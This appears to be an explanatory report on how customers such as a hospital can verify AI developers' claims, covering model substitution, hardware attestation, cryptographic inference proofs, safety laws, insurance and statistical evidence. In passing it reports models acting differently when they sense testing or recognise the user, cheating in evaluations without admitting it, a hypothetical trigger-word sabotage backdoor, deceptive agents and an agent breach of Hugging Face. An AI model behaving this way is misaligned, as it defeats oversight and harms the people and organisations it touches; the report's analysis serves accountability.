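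Neither Mistral nor any Chinese laboratory has signed. Bills in Congress could make some outside checks a legal duty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two that would rely on independent verification organisations.

Until then, customers can ask for what the accord leaves out. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit report state its assurance level, what the auditor did and did not examine, and whether the company refused access to anything. A hospital negotiating a contract in January could ask its supplier for this information, and for notice whenever a change to the model makes the findings outdated.

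## The view that proof, openness or law should replace trust

A hospital with a favorable audit report must still assume that the model answering its requests is the one the auditor examined. Some people would rather remove the need for such assumptions than look for better reasons to make them. Engineers can use hardware or mathematics to prove which model ran. Developers can publish a model's weights so outsiders can test it without asking permission. Governments can punish companies that lie about safety.

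### Swapped models

Large models are expensive to run, so a provider can save money by quietly sending some requests to a cheaper one. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family or a quantised copy of the original, which stores each weight less precisely and needs less memory. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined whether customers could detect the substitution.

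The obvious tests worked badly. Models asked about their own size or precision answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and a provider can also instruct a model to give a false name. Programs that recognise writing style can usually tell one company's model from another's, but they did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantised copy. Exam-style benchmarks hardly helped, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

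A statistical comparison of many answers did better on large models, as long as the provider used the quantised copy for every request. When the provider used it for only a fifth of requests, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. If the copy cost half as much to run, this would cut the provider's computing bill by 10% with little risk of detection.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found widespread model substitution among the unofficial resellers it audited. One reseller's "GPT-5" had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller Chinese model. These findings are not evidence that developers swap models on their own services.

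Resellers are the easiest sellers to catch substituting one model for another. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask the reseller's model to make simple choices, such as picking a number, because each model picks some answers more often than others. They then compare the results with answers from the developer's own service. An audit of 250 requests costs less than five cents and detects most cases where the reseller has completely replaced the advertised model, though a harmless change of settings can cause a false alarm. The method assumes that the developer's own service is genuine, so it can't help a hospital that buys directly from a developer it doubts.

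### What secure hardware can show

Attestation, which AAL-4 auditors would use, can also work for an ordinary customer. With secure hardware, the process goes roughly as follows.

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each processor and publishes what anyone needs to recognise its signatures.
2. The provider loads its software into a sealed area called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts this area with keys that the rest of the machine never gets.
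3. As the software loads, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. The software can do the same for the model's weights.
4. The hospital's computer sends a random number. The processor signs it together with the fingerprint, so the provider can't reuse an old statement.
5. The hospital's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they match, it encrypts its request so that only the sealed software can read it.

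AI models run mainly on graphics chips, which need the same protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the graphics chip produces its own signed report and releases its encryption keys only after both reports pass.

The hospital needs a source for the expected fingerprint. If the model's weights are published, anyone can compute it. If they are private, an auditor could record the fingerprint of the version it examined, and the hospital could then confirm that it was getting that version. This would be stronger evidence than an AAL-2 auditor's statistical comparison of outputs.

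The protection reduces performance modestly. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that NVIDIA's H100 chips handled 4–8% less work with it switched on. Cai and colleagues measured a performance loss of under 3% on a server handling 64 requests at once, but 15% on one handling a single request.

The hospital must still trust the chip maker. The method relies on the maker's keys and built-in software, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side effects such as timing (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). It also doesn't work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Designers have accepted less resistance to physical attack in return for speed, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). That is a poor trade-off when the company under suspicion owns the computers, because it has physical access to them.

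### Proving an answer with mathematics

Cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a short string that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, the developer can supply a proof that those weights produced it from the user's request. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the user learns nothing else about the weights.

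The hospital doesn't have to repeat the calculation to check it. The developer expresses every step in terms of polynomials, such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. Two different polynomials of degree *D* can agree at no more than *D* points. If the developer falsifies a step, its polynomial therefore differs from the correct one almost everywhere, and a check at one random point will almost certainly expose it. With a degree of one million and 2⁶⁴ points to choose from, the chance of missing the error is at most

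10⁶/2⁶⁴, or about 1 in 18 trillion.

Real systems combine many such checks. They calculate the random points from data the developer has already committed to, so the developer can't prepare for them.

Proving that a model computed an answer correctly used to be impractically slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion weights, so a reply of 2,000 tokens would have taken about 18 days. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a far faster prototype, FlashProve, in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, compares FlashProve with another new system, which takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it.

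| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion weights |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
| What one proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |

Sable suits models whose weights are already public. If a developer used it for a private model, the weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

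A Sable proof costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, which is affordable for occasional checks. A hospital could wait until it had received its discharge letters, choose 50 at random and ask for proofs of those alone, for a total of $3.20. If the provider had used a cheaper model for a fifth of all letters, the chance that the sample included none of the cheaper model's letters would be 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. Proofs would cost more for the largest commercial models, and the provider would have to agree to supply them.

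A provider using FlashProve or Sable would also have to serve a slightly different model. Rounding in ordinary AI calculations varies from one machine to another, so both systems prove a whole-number version of the model. In one test, the whole-number and ordinary versions of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same next token first only 86% of the time. Song's system avoids this by checking random parts of the ordinary calculation. But at its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as much computation for each proof.

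Proof of which model ran does not show that the model is aligned. A developer could commit to a badly aligned model and then prove that it produced every answer. If the model wrote careful letters when it expected doctors to check them and careless ones when it didn't, both would have valid proofs. A proof about a letter also reveals nothing about how the developer tested the model, or about stronger models that the developer keeps for itself. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check whether companies obey limits on the pace of AI development, but that would be one tool among several.

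### Published weights

A hospital that downloads a model's weights and runs it on its own computers knows which model it is using and can keep its patient records in the building. Outsiders can test the model as often as they like without telling the developer what they are looking for. They can also repeat each other's experiments years later, because the developer can't alter copies that other people hold.

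Openness helps even if the hospital rents a published model from a hosting company, because the hospital can compare the host's answers with those of a genuine copy. Cai and colleagues found that the best evidence is the probability the model assigned to each token, which can reveal even a quantised copy. The host can defeat this test by withholding the probabilities.

But people who have a model's weights may still not understand what it does. Researchers can't check weights line by line, as a programmer checks source code, so they mostly have to learn what a model does by running it. Suppose someone trained a model to sabotage its work whenever it saw a particular sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ such sequences, so a team that tried a billion every second would need nearly 200 years to try them all. Interpretability research might find the sabotage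 sooner, but it can't yet rule out sabotage of this kind.

Publishing weights is also weak evidence that a developer is careful. DeepSeek and Mistral publish weights, and both came last in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. A developer can publish a model's weights without releasing the training data, failed tests or staff objections to the launch.

The best open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by some months, and trail the models that developers keep to themselves by more. Secrecy protects profits, but developers also have a safety reason for it. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. Outsiders are therefore likely to have the least access to the models that could do the most damage.

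### Laws against false safety claims

A law can give developers a reason to be honest about things customers can't check. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars frontier model developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, and the state can penalise them for not following it.

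The law also covers unreleased models. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Someone outside the company therefore sees these summaries, although hospitals don't.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies powers to check it. New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law take a similar approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to all three laws.

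| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
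| The EU's AI Act | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU also has a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act. Signatories give regulators a safety framework and a report on each model, and usually have to let independent evaluators assess the model. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act still applies to Meta, and to any Chinese developer that offers a sufficiently powerful model in Europe.

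Fines make the condition for staying careful easier to meet. With *s*, *d*, *m* and *r* as before, and a fine *F* if the developer is caught, it becomes

*d* × (*m*/*r* + *F*) ≥ *s*.

In the earlier example, a developer could save $10 million by skipping tests and had a 2% chance of being caught. If skipping them broke the law, a $1 million fine would add only $20,000 to the average cost. Under the European penalty, a developer with $20 billion of turnover could be fined $600 million. At a 2% chance, that adds $12 million to the average cost, which alone exceeds the saving.

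Like audits, laws can make reputation a stronger deterrent by raising the chance that misconduct is discovered. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and a state lawyer who brings a case can demand documents that no customer would see.

Holding companies to their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. It is harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate testing" than a promise of six weeks of testing. Singer and colleagues list how much detail to require among the choices California must make in implementing the law. The American Enterprise Institute's report still considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

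In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups said that disclosure will keep falling short without binding standards. They want the government to write those standards and require independent audits.

SB 53 doesn't require an audit. In September 2026 California added a framework for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check AI systems against safety standards. At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid differing state laws. In their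 letter, the campaigners ask Congress to let states keep stronger rules.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill. It had never before endorsed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A few days earlier, it had asked Congress for mandatory testing and for evaluations before launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). These endorsements are weak signals by Spence's standard, because a company gives up little by supporting a bill that has not passed. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). For now, the White House accord's promise of outside auditors remains voluntary.

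### Liability and insurance

Courts can make a developer pay for harm after it happens, and insurance can turn that threat into a yearly premium. Suppose an accident would cost $100 million, and its yearly chance is 1% for a careful developer and 5% for a careless one. An insurer that could tell them apart would charge the careful developer about $1 million a year and the careless one about $5 million, plus its own costs. The careless developer could then save up to $4 million a year by becoming careful. The hospital could also learn something about each supplier's risk by asking what its cover costs. Insurers risk their own money on these judgments, so they have a reason to inspect developers closely.

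Insurance premiums become much less informative when losses are too big to insure. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and its yearly chance is 0.1% for a careful developer and 0.3% for a careless one. The careless developer imposes an extra $200 million of harm a year on average. But if no insurer will cover more than $1 billion, the yearly premiums are only about $1 million and $3 million. The $2 million difference is just 1% of the extra harm, and wouldn't pay for $10 million of safety work. Insurers also have few past AI accidents from which to estimate these chances.

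A nuclear accident could also cost more than the company responsible could pay. American law makes reactor owners buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents among themselves, but it limits their total liability. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller AI accidents that could have been catastrophes. If an accident did $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion, the developer would pay another $100 million. The developer would then pay for some of the larger risk while it still had the money. But a court would have to estimate that chance, and experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a hundred.

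Liability also can't deter failures that nobody detects.

### Who makes the regulator do its job?

Regulators can cut corners too. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models what happens when users, developers and regulators all act in their own interest. The regulators in the model can be public agencies or private audit firms.

The model uses evolutionary game theory. Users decide whether to trust and use an AI system, developers decide whether to pay extra to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to pay for proper enforcement. People copy others in their own group who are doing better, so nobody needs to work out the best strategy, and the model tracks which choices spread.

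In one set of simulations, a regulator receives 4 units of funding when a user adopts the AI, and enforcement costs it 0.5. Safe development costs a developer 0.5, and a regulator that enforces the rules fines unsafe developers 1.5. In the basic version, the regulator gets its funding whether or not it enforces the rules, so it does better by not enforcing them. Developers then stop developing AI safely because nobody fines them, and raising the fine makes no difference. People still use unsafe AI if it is somewhat useful, but they give up on AI altogether if it does more harm than good.

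Governments could reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, but this can produce a cycle. When regulators enforce the rules, developers comply, so regulators have nobody to catch. They stop enforcing, and unsafe development returns.

The outcome changes if users check the regulator's record and refuse to use AI when that record is bad. A regulator that enforces the rules then earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, while one that doesn't earns nothing because users stay away. Developers would save 0.5 by building unsafe systems but be fined 1.5, so they make their systems safe. In the simulations, conditional trust could lead to safe development, proper enforcement and full trust.

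Regulation works only if enforcement is affordable. When Alalawi and colleagues raised the cost of enforcement in their model from 0.5 to 5, a regulator that enforced the rules would lose 1 unit even with every user's support, and safe development no longer took hold reliably. Cautious users could also lose out by sometimes refusing AI that was unsafe but would still have been useful to them. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build their own ability to test large models and subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective.

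The model rests on several generous assumptions. In it, everyone knows each regulator's record, the record is accurate, and a regulator that tries to catch an unsafe developer always succeeds. Users can't choose between rival AI systems, and developers can't move abroad to escape the rules. Alalawi and colleagues also say the model doesn't fully capture the race between AI companies. The assumption about records matters most to the hospital, since it may be no better at judging an auditor than at judging an AI model. The researchers suggest that governments publish which testing methods are reliable, and register AI models so that users know which evaluation belongs to which system.

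*Trust or Check?* (2026) uses a similar model but defines trust as checking a partner less often. It concludes that easy checks are important for rewarding trustworthy developers and helping users decide how much to trust them. Without such checks, companies can shift more and more risk onto users.

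## How much do good outcomes prove?

The easiest thing for a hospital to check is whether its model has gone wrong so far. Suppose its doctors compare 10,000 of the model's discharge letters with the patients' records and find no serious error. Someone who relies on reputation would see a good reason to renew the contract, while a sceptic would point out that a careless developer's model might well have produced the same letters. How much this record proves depends on how rare the feared failures are and whether anyone would notice them.

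### What a clean record rules out

If a model fails with probability *p* at each use, and one use doesn't affect another, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this chance drops to 5% once *n* × *p* reaches about 3. After *n* clean uses, the hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about

3/*n*.

If a hospital has seen no serious errors in *n* letters, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, the hospital would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing an error by now. For 10,000 letters, the limit is about 3 in 10,000, which is reassuring about ordinary mistakes. To rule out an error that occurs once in a million letters, the hospital would need 3 million letters without one, which would take 300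 years at 10,000 letters a year.

Aircraft engineers have long faced this problem because they want some systems to fail less than once in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, one computer would have to run without a failure for about 340,000 years to show that it met this standard. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no practical amount of testing could show this. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that a fault in one would not matter. That works only if the versions rarely fail together, which practical testing could not confirm either.

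Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at what a clean record implies about the future. Take an observer who at first considers every failure rate equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* clean hours is

*t*/(*t* + *s*).

If *s* equals *t*, the chance is one half. For the hospital, *s* and *t* count letters instead of hours. The next 1,000 letters have about a 91% chance of being free of serious errors, but the next 10,000 have only an even chance.

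In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied similar reasoning to driverless cars. The benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. Kalra and Paddock found that some comparisons would need hundreds of billions of miles, and that the test fleets of the time would take decades or centuries to drive them. They concluded that test-driving alone couldn't establish safety before the cars went on sale.

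A researcher in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that this work treats a car as if people knew only its mileage. Nobody would build one without taking many precautions first, and those already justify some confidence. On this view, it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

### Why the public can learn more than one hospital

Suppose a careful developer's system fails once in 10 million uses and a careless developer's fails once in 100,000. The hospital thinks its developer is equally likely to be either kind. To update its opinion after a clean record, it divides the chance that a careful developer's system would have that record by the chance that a careless developer's would. It then multiplies its odds that the developer is careful by the result.

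| Clean uses | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Odds of "careful" multiply by | Confidence after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 90.5% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 99.0% | 36.8% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 1 million | 90.5% | 0.0045% | About 20,000 | 99.995% |

The hospital's own 10,000 letters barely change its confidence. If a good audit had already made it 90% confident, the letters would raise that to 91%. A hundred hospitals that pooled their records would be almost certain.

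A failure can be far more informative than a success, but only if people know how many uses there were. One failure in 10,000 uses is about 90 times more likely with the careless developer, so the hospital's confidence that the developer is careful should fall from 50% to about 1%. One failure in a million uses is about 200 times more likely with the careful developer, since a careless one would typically have had ten. If a newspaper reports a single accident without the number of uses, readers can't tell these cases apart.

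The calculation also assumes that people notice and report every failure. If only 1% of failures become public, a million apparently clean uses provide no more evidence than 10,000 fully checked ones, and the odds again rise by a factor of just 1.1. A low chance of discovery therefore makes the public record weaker evidence, and it also weakens the incentive in the repeat-sale formula.

Uneven reporting is worse. Suppose the careful developer publishes all its failures while the careless one lets only 1 in 100 become known. The public then sees one failure per 10 million uses from each, and can't tell them apart however many uses there are. If the careless developer hides slightly more, it will look better than the careful one.

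### Where outcomes work well as evidence

Driverless taxis come much closer to meeting these conditions. Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles on city streets, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

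Driverless taxi rides across Phoenix are much alike, and the people in a crash know that it happened. American rules require companies to report driverless car crashes to the federal government, and human drivers are a natural comparison. An AI model, by contrast, may draft a letter one minute and write software the next, and the harm from a bad answer may appear months later or never.

Outsiders have also checked an earlier part of Waymo's record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. Over about 50 million miles, the cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while the small sample from Austin showed no benefit.

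Even here, the researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and judge which of 736 crashes were serious enough to count. They kept 22%. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

Records of AI failures often omit how much the systems were used. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an AI agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and took steps to deceive. The list proves that such incidents happen, but readers can't work out a failure rate from it without knowing how many tasks agents carried out.

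Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to assess deaths separately from serious injuries. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but even if nobody had died, that distance would be enough only to show that its cars match human drivers.

### Old evidence about new tasks

Waymo's crash figures also leave out freeways, where it had driven too little for a comparison. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway in California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to drive around police vehicles holding back traffic. Six days later, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Similar incidents had led to a restriction in May, and Waymo's corrections had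 not solved the problem.

There were no injuries or collisions. The ban means that regulators saw a danger on one kind of road that a very long record on another kind hadn't ruled out. It doesn't cast doubt on the figures for city streets.

When a hospital lets a model that has drafted letters start suggesting drug doses, it has almost no outcomes to judge it by on the new task, however many letters went well. Experience from other industries may not carry over either, so a bank's honest recommendation could mislead a hospital. *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers told models to play human experts and then asked about their expertise. Given the same questions, models disclosed that they were AI 60.1% of the time when playing a financial adviser and 24.1% of the time when playing a neurosurgeon.

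The researchers also found that the overall disclosure rate rose from 23.7% to 65.8% when models had explicit permission to disclose what they were. Adding one sentence to a model's instructions can evidently make its past results a poor guide to what it will do next.

### A record that belongs to an older version

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, makes a related objection to Waymo's mileage. He told Sataua that the company keeps changing its software and vehicles, so today's car may differ from the one that drove many of those miles.

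Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total because the service has grown quickly. Splitting the record by software version would leave too few miles to draw firm conclusions about each one, and researchers commonly combine versions when they study other safety technology. Waymo uses separate tests and a safety case to decide whether each new version is ready. This is a reasonable defence of the average, but Waymo is conceding that the average alone can't show that the latest version is ready.

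AI developers also change their products often. If a hospital uses a model to draft 10,000 letters a year and the supplier replaces it every three months, each version drafts only 2,500. The hospital's own use of one version can therefore never bring the bound on serious errors below about 12 in 10,000. Counting letters from earlier versions would lower the bound, but that assumes the new version is at least as good.

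A run of good outcomes can end even after an update that doesn't change the model itself. On 5 August 2025 a fault in Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. Two more faults followed later that month. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, some users complained in early August, but the company had trouble distinguishing their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its own tests did not detect the problem.

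The small share of requests affected helps to explain this. Suppose users are normally dissatisfied with 5% of answers, and with 25% of those from the wrong servers. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so dissatisfaction would have risen only to about 5.2%. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%, which would have raised dissatisfaction to 8.2%. Some users were affected much more than others, because the system tended to keep sending a person's later messages to the same wrong server.

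Anthropic began investigating in late August as complaints grew. On 9 September it confirmed in a public notice in *Model output quality* (2025) that faults had made some answers worse. On 17 September it closed the incident and pointed users to a detailed explanation. Some users had therefore been right about the worse answers for about a month before Anthropic confirmed the problem.

Users couldn't tell why the answers were worse. Secretly substituting a cheaper model might have caused similar complaints, and Anthropic felt it had to say that it never reduces quality because of demand. Outsiders have only its word for that, although it described the faults in enough detail for engineers to judge whether its explanation was plausible.

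The episode somewhat supports the view that reputation works. Many customers noticed that something was wrong, and the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic*, a blog post about the affair, that the company's reputation for reliability had "taken a notable hit". But users could see these faults, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer. If the faults had instead made the model slightly more likely to omit a patient's allergy, customers might never have complained.

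### Models that respond to who is asking

A developer could try to make up for the limits of ordinary use by running millions of tests before launch. Those tests are useful only to the extent that the model behaves the same way in them as it would elsewhere.

Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its "most aligned" model by its own measures. But Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, couldn't rule out that the model rarely deceived testers partly because it realised it was being tested. In the earlier example, suppose a careless developer's model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. A million clean tests would then be only as much evidence as 100,000, and would make the developer 2.7 times more likely to be careful instead of 20,000 times.

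A model's behavior can also depend on who seems to be asking. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, and their colleagues reported an experiment with 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI. The others were unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and members of the public. The team gave Claude each person's name, email address and occupation, and then gave it the same tasks for every identity: predicting its own conduct in ethical dilemmas, estimating its chance of solving hard problems, grading answers, and responding to borderline requests.

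*User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, found small average effects. When the user was a famous AI figure, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. Unknown people at the same organisations had a weaker effect in the same direction, so an evaluator's employer alone might slightly alter a result.

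Some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, the model's confidence fell by 5 points and the share of trials in which it stopped to reason rose by 25 percentage points. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but 8 of the 10 with the largest effects. In another comparison, 22 of 24 models from several developers were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, though the difference was statistically significant for only 16.

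Claude was less suspicious of borderline requests from Askell and more suspicious of the same requests from another well-known researcher, so the changes weren't simply a show of better behaviour. Zhong and colleagues saw no obvious harm in the situations they tested, but they worry that safety tests, which often use invented names, may miss behaviour that depends on a real person's identity.

Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal that it treats users differently based on who they are. An older Chinese model, GLM-4.6, mentioned who the user was in 64% of the reasoning the team examined. The latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time, yet they also treated users differently. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

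Experts disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants evaluators to sample a model's work when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling everyday use "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Krywko quotes both in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Both could be right, because samples of everyday work avoid artificial tests but contain few of the rare situations that worry people most.

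### When success hides a failure

A model may also produce a good result by cheating, and a hospital that counts only finished work would record this as a success. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. For example, models searched the internet for solutions or probed the software that was marking them. CyberScoop reports that they didn't acknowledge what they were doing, and that fewer than half called it wrong when a user challenged them. The institute found no link between how capable a model was and how readily it cheated, and suspected that the differences came from training methods.

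Frequent cheating is easy to measure if someone examines how the model did the work as well as the result. Suppose one model cheats in 4% of its runs and another in 1%. Over a hundred runs, the first would have about a 98% chance of cheating at least once, and the second about a 63% chance. A hospital could run such a test on its own tasks before signing a contract. Finding no cheating would still be weaker evidence about other tasks, and a model might cheat less because it recognised the test.

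### An accident with a model no customer had used

Customers may learn nothing from their own results about the models a developer keeps for itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mainly on an internal OpenAI research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, was also involved, with some of its usual safeguards turned off for testing. A hospital could have used OpenAI's products all summer without an error and seen no sign that anything was wrong.

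Outsiders learned what had happened in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face; the company didn't know which model it used |
| 21 July | The agent had used OpenAI models, including one not yet released |
| 28 July | The unreleased model was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never planned to sell |
| 26 August | OpenAI had missed warning signs weeks before the break-in |

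Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face at first couldn't identify the model, even after reconstructing more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. OpenAI linked the breach to its model on 20 July and announced this the next day, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A week later OpenAI (2026) added that the unreleased model was a research prototype, which it had since deactivated.

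The August disclosures are better evidence of how careful OpenAI was than the break-in itself is. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Customers could not see any of them and learned of the first about three months later.

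Supporters of relying on reputation can point out that the truth came out. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. METR and Redwood Research, both outside organisations, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's full report. By then, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company.

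But discovery began with a victim outside OpenAI that kept good records of its own. The agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, and if they had broken into only those, the public would have depended on the company to disclose it. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data or how its products worked, so even customers who watched their results closely would have had nothing to report.

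Anthropic and Meta did not report their own incidents until the following weeks. A hospital that compared the three companies' public records on 20 July would have found no such incident for any of them.

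## Do developers keep safety promises when they are costly?

A hospital that can learn little from outcomes can check whether its supplier keeps its promises. Since 2023 developers have made safety promises to governments and the public and in their own policies, and several of these are now due. If costly signals work, the promises that are most expensive to keep should be the most informative, but sceptics expect developers to drop them.

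A promise is good evidence about a developer if it was specific enough to break, keeping it required a large sacrifice, and outsiders could tell whether the developer kept it. Suppose a sincere developer keeps 95% of its promises regardless of the sacrifice, while an opportunistic one keeps 95% of those that require little sacrifice but only 30% of those that require a large one. A hospital that thinks its supplier is equally likely to be either kind can't learn which it has by seeing it keep even ten promises that require little sacrifice. Seeing the supplier keep one that requires a large sacrifice should raise the hospital's confidence that the supplier is sincere from 50% to 76%, while seeing it break one should lower that confidence to about 7%.

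Those figures hold only if everyone sees whether the developer kept its promise. If outsiders notice only one broken promise in five, hearing of no breach raises the hospital's confidence to only about 54%. Vague promises cause a similar problem, because people can argue endlessly about whether the developer broke them.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to have people attack their models to find flaws, to protect unreleased weights from theft and to report what their models could and couldn't do. The agreement had no penalties and nobody to monitor it.

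Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence of what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

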